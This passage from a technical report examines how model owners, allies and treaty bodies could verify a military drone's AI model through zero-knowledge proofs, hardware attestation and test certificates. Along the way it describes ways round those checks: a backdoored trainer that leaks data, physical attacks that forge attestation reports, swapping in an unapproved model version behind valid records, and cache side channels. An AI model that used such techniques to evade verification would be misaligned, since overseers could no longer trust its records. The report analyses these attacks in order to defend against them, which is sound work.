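Some later work makes the calculation exactly repeatable, so the verifier no longer has to accept any difference. Other researchers have designed incentives that make cheating unprofitable, although Akgül and colleagues note that these incentives don't verify the numbers.

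A verifier who replays training steps sees the weights and the training data, so most allies and all rivals can't fill that role. But a military buyer could send a cleared inspector to the contractor's site. For that buyer, replaying is probably more practical than a zero-knowledge proof, since repeating a step takes only about as long as running it the first time.

### Proving that training protected its data

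Suppose an ally lends satellite images for training version 4.2, and an enemy later captures the drone. By probing the model, the enemy might find out whether a particular image was in the training data, and so what the ally's satellites had seen. Differential privacy limits this risk. A training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible models,

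P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, adding or removing one satellite image can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. It meets a slightly weaker condition, which adds a very small probability to that upper limit.

Examining a finished model isn't enough to confirm how it was trained. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a training program with a backdoor that, once activated, outputs the training data instead of the usual model. Someone who sees only the usual model would have no sign of the backdoor, so the trainer has to provide evidence about the training itself.

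VeriDP proves that the trainer capped the gradients and added the noise. Xia and colleagues list proving times of 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters. At those rates, proving one pass through 50,000 images would take about five hours to five days. An earlier system, Confidential-DPproof, took about 100 hours for a model that reached 91% accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 images, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023).

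*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes using a trusted execution environment in the computer's main processor to monitor training on ordinary graphics processors. This adds modest overhead, but the verifier has to trust the processor's maker. An ally that already buys its chips from the same company may accept that.

### Auditing the finished model

A buyer that can find out how well a model works may not need to know how the contractor trained it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for language models. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the proof covers none of the training steps.

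1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves the resulting value.

The time required doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights of the smaller models took another 138 to 206 seconds, but later audits can reuse the commitment. They got these figures by timing the main operations separately on synthetic data and adding up the results, not by timing a complete proof.

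The auditor can also measure the difference in the model's error between two groups, or how the model responds to requests it should refuse. But a model that the contractor stole, or trained on forbidden data, could pass such tests as easily as a legitimate one.

Liang and colleagues and Xia and colleagues collected most of these figures from the systems' developers:

| System | What one proof covers | Parameters | Proving time |
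|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One full training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| VFT | One LoRA step | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| VeriDP | Private training, per example | Up to 11.2 million | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | A private training run | 41,000 | 100 hours |
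| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's result on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds |

### A test certificate for version 4.2

Suppose version 4.2 has to label at least 950 of 1,000 secret images correctly. Let *T* be the list of images *x*ᵢ and their correct labels *y*ᵢ. The prover shows that it knows *W*, *T* and two random numbers such that:

*c*_W = Com(*W*, *r*_W), *c*_T = Com(*T*, *r*_T) and *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*₁₀₀₀ ≥ 950

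Here *b*ᵢ is 1 if the model's highest-scoring label for *x*ᵢ is *y*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The proof covers 1,000 runs of the model, followed by a check that the total minus 950 isn't negative. An ally who verifies it learns that the model met the threshold, but not the exact score, the images or the weights. At the earlier rough estimate of 15 minutes per image, the proof would take one processor core about ten days, or 25 cores about ten hours.

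The buyer and the contractor would proceed as follows:

1. The military commits to the images and labels, so it can't change them after seeing the model's answers.
2. The contractor commits to the weights of the rounded model that it will deliver.
3. The military shows the contractor the images in a secure facility.
4. The contractor runs the model and produces the proof.
5. The military checks the proof and can pass it on to others.

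If the contractor saw the images before committing to the weights, it could deliver a model that scored 100% by storing the 1,000 correct labels but could not recognise any other image.

Step 3 is necessary because an ordinary zero-knowledge proof has one prover who knows all the secrets, here both the weights and the images. The images stay hidden from allies and courts, but the military can't safely reuse them to test the contractor's next model because the contractor has seen them. An independent laboratory that both sides trusted could instead hold the weights and the images and produce the proof.

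Secure multi-party computation would let the two sides run the test without revealing their inputs to each other. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system that takes 30 seconds and exchanges gigabytes of data to run ResNet-50 on one image, so 1,000 images would take more than eight hours. The system also assumes that both sides follow the procedure.

The contractor shouldn't choose the test images, because it could pick easy ones. The military has a better incentive, since it will have to use the model, but an office with a deadline may also prefer an easy test. If the certificate is meant for an ally or a treaty body, the military is also under suspicion. It could commit to a pool of, say, 20,000 images. After the contractor has committed to the model, random numbers that neither side controls would select 1,000 images from the pool. The ally or treaty body would still need assurance that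 the pool was realistic and the labels were correct.

Outsiders also need to know how many models failed. A model with a true accuracy of 94% has about a 10% chance of getting at least 950 of 1,000 test cases right by luck. If a contractor submits 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%. The military should therefore keep a record of every attempt.

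### What a score of 97% supports

If version 4.2 labels 970 of the 1,000 images correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1000) ≈ 0.011

or about one percentage point. The model's accuracy is therefore probably between 96% and 98% on images taken in similar conditions. If the military took all the images over desert in summer, the result shows very little about snow, smoke or a new type of camera.

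The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but a thousand frames from one flight may show the same ten vehicles. The margin of error would then be much wider than one point, but the proof would look the same.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 50 of the images show civilian trucks and all 30 errors are among them. The model is then wrong about 60% of civilian trucks and still scores 97%. The certificate should therefore include a separate threshold for civilian vehicles, and testing it would require many more images of them. With only 50 trucks and three errors, the margin of error would be about seven points. Reducing it to one point at 97% accuracy would take roughly 1,100 trucks.

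### Robustness

An enemy will try to disguise vehicles in ways that the test images don't cover. A model is robust around an image *x* if it gives the same label to every image *x*′ within a set distance *d*:

*f*(*W*, *x*′) = *f*(*W*, *x*) whenever ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *d*

There are far too many such images to test them all, and exact methods of proving robustness need a lot of computation. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) uses random samples instead. Verifiable random numbers determine the inputs, so the prover can't choose convenient ones, and the proof covers the model's calculation on each input. Han tested this only on simple synthetic networks, which are much simpler than a model that recognises vehicles in aerial video.

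Even at full scale, sampling would give limited protection. If 300 random changes to an image all leave the label the same, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such changes would alter it. This is useful evidence about sensor noise, but an enemy will search for the rare paint pattern that does alter the label, and that pattern may change the image by more than *d*.

### ZKMLOps and the military buyer

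Scaramuzza and colleagues developed ZKMLOps in 2025 as a framework for organising such audits. Before an audit, an engineer records its purpose, the model and stage it concerns, and the chosen proof system and its weaknesses. The software then runs the setup, exchanges the keys, produces the proof and verifies it, checking at each step that the necessary files exist. An organisation can replace the proof system without rebuilding the rest.

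In one example, a bank has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model. The bank commits to the model, including its lookup tables and settings, and the regulator validates a set of inputs. The bank then proves that the committed model produced a given score from one of those inputs. The auditor sees neither the model nor the customer's data.

Scaramuzza and colleagues tested two proof systems, ezkl and snarkjs, on a desktop-class Apple computer:

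| Model | Parameters | Proof system | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 110 | ezkl | 0.61 seconds |
| Logistic regression | 110 | snarkjs | 0.41 seconds |
| Small neural network | 7,800 | ezkl | 0.74 seconds |
| MobileNet-v2, smallest version | 415,000 | ezkl | 7.9 seconds |
| MobileNet-v2, largest version | 3.5 million | ezkl | 7.8 seconds |

For logistic regression, ezkl checked proofs in half the time snarkjs took, but its proofs were larger (33 kilobytes compared with 21). The framework itself added about half a second per audit.

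The times for the different versions of MobileNet-v2, an image-recognition network, are surprisingly similar, given that the largest needs 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that ezkl pads each calculation to a standard size, and that it used the same size for every version. They ran each version only once, so a buyer should repeat the test before relying on the result. If 7.8 seconds per image is right, a certificate for 1,000 images would take a little over two hours.

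Most of the procedure would suit a military buyer and a contractor, with the buyer's test images replacing the regulator's approved inputs. But the framework assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs it, so the buyer would have to inspect the contractor's computer or provide its own.

The bank can accept a proof system that a future quantum computer could break, because its audits matter for only five to ten years. A weapon may stay in service for 30 years, so the military might prefer a hash-based system such as Stwo, which should resist quantum computers but has larger proofs that take longer to check. The tests covered only proofs of inference, so ZKMLOps is still untested for audits of training data or training steps.

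### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined but reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers reviewing a drone that recognises targets need to know how it performs in the conditions where the military plans to use it, including how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

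A test certificate could link that evidence to a particular model. The review file would contain the commitments to version 4.2 and its test images, a description of the conditions in which the force took the images, and the thresholds for each type of vehicle. If someone attached the results for version 4.1 by mistake, the commitments wouldn't match. The state's own lawyers can often see the test results anyway, so the certificate would help them most when a company refuses to hand over its weights.

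Additional Protocol I doesn't require states to publish their reviews. A state could keep a review secret and still use the certificate to show an ally that the reviewed model met a threshold for civilian vehicles.

Even a minor update changes the commitment to the weights, so the certificate in the file no longer applies. The lawyers would have to decide in advance which updates need a full review. For the others, they could require a new certificate based on fresh images, and reopen the review if the updated model missed a threshold.

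## How can anyone know that the approved model is the one running?

If lawyers approve version 4.2 of a model and a technician later loads version 4.1, a test certificate or proof of inference for version 4.2 stays valid. The verifier therefore also needs evidence from the weapon itself, either from inspectors who examine it or from a chip that reports which software it is running.

### Inspecting part of the drone

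*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to check that AI can't control a function that a treaty reserves for humans, such as firing. Reading all of a drone's software would take too long and expose too many secrets, so the paper suggests dividing the drone into "verification zones", where inspectors may read the code, and "quarantine zones", where they may not and must assume that AI is in control.

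Mittelsteadt's example is a drone that must not use force without a human decision:

1. The state and the inspectors agree that the subsystem that releases weapons is a verification zone. Fuel management and other irrelevant parts stay closed.
2. The inspectors check whether the weapons subsystem contains AI.
3. They trace where its commands come from.
4. If a command can come from a quarantine zone, they can't rule out that AI sent it. If commands come only from a verification zone without AI, the drone passes.

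A "checkpoint", a short program that passes on only authorised commands, would sit between the weapons subsystem and the rest of the drone. It might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but block an order to fire from the same source. Inspectors could concentrate on this one program, since every command to the weapons subsystem has to go through it.

For the strike on the supposed missile launcher, a checkpoint could show that the recognition model had no way to fire the missile. It wouldn't show which version of the model put the label on the operator's screen, because the force would probably keep it in a quarantine zone.

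Mittelsteadt raised several objections to the scheme. The parts of existing drones are often too interconnected to separate, and sending every command through one point may slow the system down. Opening code to inspectors also makes it easier to attack, and states may refuse a scheme that costs them money and reduces their military advantage. Mittelsteadt expected the necessary changes to come gradually, as forces designed new weapons.

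Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors hash the code they inspect, keep the hash and compare it with a new one at the next visit to detect changes made between visits. They could do the same for closed zones, including the weights of version 4.2. A "hashing device" on the drone could also broadcast a new hash from time to time.

Mittelsteadt worried that someone might break the hash function, but thought this extremely unlikely. A more practical problem is that if the drone's ordinary software computes the hash, a modified program can return the hash of the approved version. A component that this software can't alter has to compute the hash instead.

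Mittelsteadt also suggested a sensor that would learn the normal pattern of electromagnetic radiation from the drone's electronics and report any unfamiliar pattern. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. But jamming equipment and ageing circuits can also change the pattern, and the sensor might miss a switch from version 4.2 to version 4.1 if both perform the same operations on different numbers.

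### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Secure boot stops a computer from starting unapproved software. The chip holds a fixed public key, or a hash of one, and uses it to check the signature on the first program that loads. That program checks the next, and so on. If a signature is wrong, the computer stops. Secure boot gives an outsider no evidence of which software is running. An older version, such as 4.1, may also pass because the same developer once signed it, so the chip also has to enforce a minimum version.

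Remote attestation gives the outsider evidence. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how it works on AMD's server processors, where the trusted execution environment protects a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). In slightly simplified form, the steps are:

1. In the factory, AMD fuses a secret into each chip. Ordinary software can't read it.
2. When the virtual machine starts, a small separate processor on the chip hashes its initial memory one page at a time. Each new hash includes the previous one, along with the page's contents, address and permissions.
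3. The verifier sends a random number. The virtual machine passes it to the small processor and requests a report.
4. The small processor puts the final hash, the random number, the firmware versions and the chip's identity into a report of about one kilobyte. It signs the report with a key derived from the fused secret and the firmware versions.
5. The verifier uses AMD's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine AMD chip and that nobody has revoked it, then checks the signature.
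6. The verifier compares the contents of the report with the values it expects.

Even loading the same pages in a different order changes the final hash. Intel's and Arm's systems use different names and details but follow much the same steps.

Without step 6, the signature shows only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. The verifier has to know which hash belongs to the approved software. The developer must therefore be able to rebuild the software with the same bytes each time, because even a different time stamp inside a program file changes the hash. The hash identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is any good, so a backdoor that was in the program when the force approved it would pass every check.

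Neural networks often run on a graphics processor, which needs its own attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier checks separate reports from an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor. The graphics processor releases the keys for the protected session only after the attestation succeeds.

### Adding the weights to the report

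The hash in step 2 covers the software present at the start, but not files the virtual machine loads later. A model's weights are often in such a file. A drone could therefore run the approved program with version 4.1's weights and still produce a valid report.

To prevent this, the approved program can hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the report. AMD's report format has 64 bytes for data that the software chooses, which is enough for a hash of the weights and the verifier's random number. The verifier can rely on the hash because the report also shows that nobody had altered the program that computed it.

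*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further and signs each result:

*σ* = Sign(H(*π*, input, model, output), random number)

Here *π* is the standing instruction a language model receives before the user's question. For the drone, the signature would cover the image, version 4.2 and the result "missile launcher, 0.91". The system's designers call this a "proof of inference", although it isn't a zero-knowledge proof and the verifier must trust the hardware. Hardware reports are slow to produce, so the system uses one to authenticate a signing key, then signs later results with that key. EVOLVE, the system in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), similarly provides evidence for individual operations.

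None of this rules out an attack after the program has started. If an enemy exploits a bug to take over the program in flight, a report made before take-off won't show it.

### Trusting hardware or trusting mathematics

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | This software started on this chip | The committed model gives this output for this input |
| Speed | Milliseconds to check a report; little slowdown in good designs | Perhaps 15 minutes of computing for one aerial image |
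| What the verifier must trust | The chip's maker, and whoever has the chip | The mathematics, the checking software and, in some systems, a secret setup |
| What the verifier learns | Hashes, firmware versions and usually the chip's identity | Only that the statement is true |
| If an enemy captures the drone | The enemy may extract the signing key and forge reports | The enemy still can't prove a false statement |

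Attestation is fast enough to use in flight. Measurements in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) imply that checking an Intel report takes about 14 milliseconds locally and about 120 through a remote service. Sending a one-kilobyte report over the 100-kilobit link assumed earlier would take less than a tenth of a second.

Running the model inside protected hardware can also be quick. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a design that cut VGG-16's running time in one of Intel's older systems from 26 times normal to 1.09 times. Producing a cryptographic proof of the same calculation takes far longer.

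This difference in speed helps explain why companies mostly choose hardware. *ZK-SR117* (2026), which proposes zero-knowledge proofs for bank supervision, acknowledges that trusted execution environments are industry's main way to prove compliance without revealing data. The bank runs its calculation in this protected hardware, and the examiner trusts the manufacturer. Song objects that this only moves the trust to the chipmaker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to leaks through side channels such as timing.

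Attestation can also reveal more than an armed force would like. A rival that collected a year's reports could use the chip identities to count the drones and follow individual ones from base to base. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key whose certificate leaves out the chip's identity. A treaty could adopt similar keys, but inspectors would then find it harder to tell which drone had signed a report.

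### When the suspect has the chip

Trusted execution environments suit cloud computing because they separate three roles. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. In a military drone, the force both runs the chip and controls the data, and it can keep the chip in a workshop for as long as it likes. Research from 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the protections of trusted execution environments on current Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips, and in some cases forge attestation reports.

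Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption did not cover such attacks and that it didn't plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity feature on newer processors against some of the attacks, and advised verifiers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after researchers extended their work to newer processors.

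AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no plans for a fix. AMD did release fixes for another attack that requires physical access, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes those fixes as an additional layer of defence.

These replies are reasonable for cloud customers, because a large provider guards its buildings and would lose business if customers caught it tampering with its own machines. But the replies don't help a treaty body much, because the state under suspicion is also the one guarding the drones.

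Sakurai's partial remedy is for the organisation that holds a machine to sign a certificate for the unique identity of its chip. The verifier checks that the chip named in the attestation report is the one in the certificate, which adds about five milliseconds. This stops an attacker from passing off a chip in a private workshop as one in a guarded data centre. A headquarters could use this to confirm that a report came from one of its own drones. A treaty body, though, would be relying on a certificate signed by the party it was checking, and Sakurai's design explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

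The same hardware can provide good evidence to a verifier who controls the machine and poor evidence to one who does not. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses Intel and Nvidia hardware to attest to properties of large models, and assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically or swaps the graphics processors. A military that wanted a contractor's test results could meet this assumption by keeping the machine in its own building, but a rival state could not do the same with a drone that its opponent flies.

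### Captured drones

An enemy that recovers a crashed drone may be able to extract the weights of version 4.2 from its chip in a laboratory and use them to design camouflage. Zero-knowledge proofs don't protect against this, because the drone has to carry its weights to recognise anything.

The enemy may also extract the signing key and use it to forge evidence of an unlawful strike. The damage should be limited to one drone, since each AMD chip derives its own key. With Sakurai's certificates, the force could revoke its endorsement of the lost chip without waiting for AMD. But the enemy could still backdate a false report, so the treaty body would have to reject any report from that chip unless it had received the report's hash before the capture.

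*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, which would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip if it detected an intruder. Its designers expect that high physical security could take several years. A version for drones would also have to distinguish an intruder from a hard landing, or an honest force could lose the keys it needs to sign its records.

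### Chips from another country

Asad and colleagues list what a user of AMD's system must trust: that the silicon contains no backdoor, that AMD keeps its root keys secure, that the firmware has no exploitable flaws and that AMD's server supplies authentic certificates. A state that imports its chips must trust a foreign company on all four points, and any government that can pressure that company. Anyone who controlled the root keys could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, and ordinary software could then use that key to sign false reports.

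Outsiders would struggle to detect such a flaw. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's protected graphics processors, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Certificates can also compromise secrecy. A verifier that doesn't already have a copy of a chip's certificate requests it from AMD's server, so a foreign company may learn which drone someone is checking and when.

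A state could make its own chips, but then its rival would have even less reason to trust the reports. The guarantee processor's designers recommend open designs such as OpenTitan, which anyone can study. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the factory built the published design, perhaps by cutting open a random sample of chips. The drone could also carry chips from two rival states and require both to sign, so that a false report would need both keys. Zero-knowledge proofs have an advantage here because the verifier can check them on its own computer, whatever chip produced them.

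### How ready the hardware is

Ansari reviewed proposals for using hardware to govern AI and rated 20 mechanisms. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, while "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. These ratings are the most relevant to a weapon:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
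| Remote attestation with commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that can resist a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of the work done on AI chips | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Requires R&D |
| A sealed guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Training that can start only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

The ratings mostly concern data centres, where a few sites hold many chips. Inspecting a fleet of drones that moves between bases would be harder. Ansari alone assigned the ratings, based on a judgement of the published literature, but chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

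*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing models in use on a similar scale. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five, so the individual ratings are somewhat uncertain. The finding about states still fits the drone closely, because the armed force both runs the model and holds the hardware.

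Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, much as nuclear inspectors rely on signs of interference. A state with a specialised laboratory can alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore considers a backdoor inserted during manufacturing more serious, because it affects an entire production run. The argument from expense is stronger for detecting a secret fleet of autonomous drones than for investigating a single disputed strike, where a state might need to alter only one chip.

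Drones have further problems that data centres don't. Ansari warns that security demonstrated in data centres may not carry over to small devices and cites tests that found continuing design flaws in systems based on TrustZone, Arm's older form of protected processing. Arm has a newer system, but Sakurai had to test it in an emulator because no production hardware was available. Cryptography built into a chip is also hard to update. If researchers break a signature method during a weapon's 30 years of service, the force may have to replace the chip.

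### Combining attestation and proofs

A force could combine attestation with a proof of inference as follows:

1. Before take-off, the drone's chip attests to the program and the hash of version 4.2's weights.
2. At 14:07, the program signs the hashes of the image and the weights, together with the label and score. The console includes this signature in the engagement record.
3. Weeks later, a server on the ground proves that version 4.2 gives that label and score for that image.

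The attestation would probably contain an ordinary hash of the weights, while the proof uses a polynomial commitment. The force would have to prove once for each model version that both values were computed from the same weights.

Suppose the force has extracted the drone's signing key and wants to blame the software for a strike on an empty field. With attestation alone, the force could sign a false record showing that version 4.2 detected a missile launcher there. If the proof were also required, the force would need an image that version 4.2 does label as a missile launcher. But it could still use version 4.1 to guide the strike while running version 4.2 in the background to produce a record that passes both checks, and neither check would reveal this.

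Protected hardware can also check work done by a faster chip that the verifier doesn't trust. *Toward Web 4.0* describes a design by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh in which a graphics processor does the heavy calculations and a protected area verifies them, using the kind of random check that compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. The design made verifiable inference 6 to 20 times as fast for VGG-16 and MobileNet. A drone with an AI chip that can't attest to its own work might use the same arrangement.

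*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a control point that refuses an AI agent's action in software deployment or medicine unless the required evidence is valid. When the evidence depends on a calculation, the control point accepts either attestation or a zero-knowledge proof, provided the code's hash matches a registered one. Each piece of evidence has an expiry time because the facts may change between the check and the action.

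Mittelsteadt's checkpoint could apply the same rule to the drone. It would pass on the command to fire only if it had the officer's signature and a recent attestation report for version 4.2. If reports expired after five minutes, one from 13:50 would be too old for a strike at 14:08. The drone could check a new report on board, so jamming wouldn't prevent the check. But a faulty chip could disable the weapon during a fight. Commanders would probably insist on an override, and the checkpoint would then have to record every use.

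## What could an adversary learn from a proof, or forge?

A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's secrets, but anyone who obtains the proof learns the statement it proves. For the drone strike, that statement includes the label "missile launcher", the score of 0.91 and the commitment to version 4.2's weights. An enemy can also see when the force published the proof. If proofs appear within hours of each strike, the enemy can count them to learn how often the force attacks, so the force would do better to publish them in monthly batches.

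Reusing the same commitment also lets an adversary see when the force changes its model, because *c*_W changes too. If two squadrons use the same *c*_W, the adversary can tell that camouflage that works against one will work against the other. The force could instead make a fresh commitment to the weights for each proof and prove that they match a model on its approved list. This takes more computation, and the verifier no longer learns which approved model was used, so version 4.1 would pass if nobody had taken it off the list.

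### The model's architecture

Many proof systems also reveal the network's architecture. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that all the earlier systems it reviewed do so, although developers often treat the architecture as highly sensitive. In zkLLM, for example, the architecture is part of the public statement. According to *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025), earlier systems for image-recognition networks expose the number and order of the layers, the size of the grids of weights that slide across the picture, how far the grids move at each step, and any connections that skip layers.

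An enemy who knew all this could train a similar network on its own pictures of vehicles and test camouflage against it. Patterns that fool one network often fool another, though testing against the stolen weights would be more reliable.

Newer systems can hide the architecture. In Guo and colleagues' design, the prover commits to the architecture as well as the weights, and proves that the committed architecture is valid. For VGG-16, with 64 proofs made together, this took only 30% longer than a leading system that reveals the architecture. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the prover splits the network into matrix operations, proves each one, and then proves that all these proofs are correct. The verifier sees only this final proof. A later design, in *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct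 Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026), can scale to networks with up to a billion parameters.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), hiding the architecture usually makes the equations more complex and rules out some shortcuts designed for a particular network. But hiding it may deprive the verifier of less assurance than it seems, because Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof for a large declared architecture doesn't guarantee that the prover did a large model's work.

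The model's architecture can also leak from the computer that makes the proof. Deng, Liu and colleagues (*ZKCache*, 2026) ran an ordinary program on the same processor as the prover and measured how the two competed for the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. They tested two proof systems, one of them ezkl, on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They identified layer types with 98.6% accuracy and layer settings with 93.2% accuracy from the cache measurements alone. They did not try to recover weights or images.

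Their defence makes similar layers look alike to such a program, and it increased total running time by 53% in a test with VGG-16. A force could avoid the problem by making its proofs on a server nobody else uses, as it presumably would for secret weights anyway. A contractor that rents computers in a shared data centre is more exposed.

### Ten questions are enough to find a score

A proof that version 4.2's accuracy is above a threshold reveals very little, but several such proofs can reveal the accuracy itself. Suppose the model labels 937 of 1,000 secret test images correctly, and an ally may ask for proofs about any threshold it likes. The ally starts at 50% and then always picks the middle of the remaining range:

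| Question | Is the accuracy at least … | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%? | Yes | 50% to 100% |
| 2 | 75%? | Yes | 75% to 100% |
| 3 | 87.5%? | Yes | 87.5% to 100% |
| 4 | 93.75%? | No | 87.5% to 93.75% |
| 5 | 90.63%? | Yes | 90.63% to 93.75% |
| 6 | 92.19%? | Yes | 92.19% to 93.75% |
| 7 | 92.97%? | Yes | 92.97% to 93.75% |
| 8 | 93.36%? | Yes | 93.36% to 93.75% |
| 9 | 93.55%? | Yes | 93.55% to 93.75% |
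| 10 | 93.65%? | Yes | 93.65% to 93.75% |

Each answer halves the range, so *n* answers leave 1/2ⁿ of it, and ten leave 1/1,024. With 1,000 images, 937 is the only possible score in the final range, so the ally knows the exact result. Refusing to answer question 4 would not have helped, because an ally who gets a proof whenever the answer is yes will take a refusal as a no.

Answers about overlapping sets of images can reveal even more. Say the force shows that the model got 937 of the 1,000 images right, and later that it got 890 right out of the 900 taken without snow. An enemy could subtract to find that the model got only 47 of the 100 snow images right, which the force never meant to disclose. The enemy would then know to move its launchers when there is snow.

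Secrets can leak even if nobody chooses the questions. Suppose the force publishes the score of every label that appeared on an operator's screen, and labels appear only if they score at least 0.85, a threshold the force keeps secret. If the published scores are spread evenly between 0.85 and 1, the lowest of 100 scores will on average be about 0.8515, close enough to the threshold to help someone designing camouflage.

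Baker and colleagues recommend yes-or-no results where secrecy matters most. They note that even a few kilobytes of output could reveal algorithms or small amounts of data, while large models' weights may take up terabytes. Capping output therefore protects large secrets much better than small ones. If version 4.2's weights take up one gigabyte, copying them through yes-or-no answers would take about eight billion questions, compared with ten for the accuracy.

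The better defence is to fix the questions in advance. When they sign an arrangement, the force and its allies could agree that each new model gets one proof, at a threshold of 95%, on one set of images. Asking again would then reveal nothing new. The limit has to cover all the allies together, because they can pool their answers, as well as questions about subsets such as the snow images.

Fixed questions make it harder to investigate a suspicion that nobody foresaw. Baker and colleagues describe arrangements in which auditors receive a set amount of information beyond a yes-or-no answer, and suggest allowing more if the findings are ambiguous. A force could reserve a few extra answers for such cases.

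### Errors in the equations

Soundness applies to the equations the prover has to satisfy, so if a programmer leaves one out, a false statement can pass. In the rounded network, for instance, leaving out the condition on the remainder would let a prover choose a wrong result for every division.

A flaw of this kind went unnoticed for four years in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. BlockSec (2026), a security firm, traced it to one missing condition, which should have forced two values to be equal. Without it, someone could have created counterfeit coins undetected. Researcher Taylor Hornby found the flaw with the help of an AI model that carried out the detailed checks. Developers deployed an emergency fix on June 1, 2026, and a network upgrade followed on June 3.

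The repair could not show whether anyone had already used the flaw. According to the disclosure, *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, cryptography alone can't determine this because the system hides payment details. The developers thought counterfeiting was unlikely. The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply* reports a plan for a further upgrade that would let anyone check that the supply of coins is genuine.

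An armed force would face the same doubt about its old proofs, but could resolve it more easily because it still holds the weights, the images and the random numbers behind its commitments. It can prove the same statements again with corrected software, using the commitments that the treaty body already has. If it can't produce a new proof for a strike, that strike needs investigating. The force must therefore keep the secret data for as long as the proofs matter, even after the treaty body has accepted them.

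Developers may remove conditions to make proofs faster. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* found that checks on intermediate values made up as much as 48.7% of the equations in the machine-learning systems it examined. Some of these checks are redundant because other equations already guarantee the same thing, but removing one that only looks redundant creates the kind of vulnerability that Zcash had.

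Software can find some missing conditions. *SoK* (2026) reviewed six automated tools and found that they catch some local errors but do worse on whole projects. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification, has mostly covered isolated parts. A force could prove its most important claims with two independently written systems, since both are unlikely to lack the same condition.

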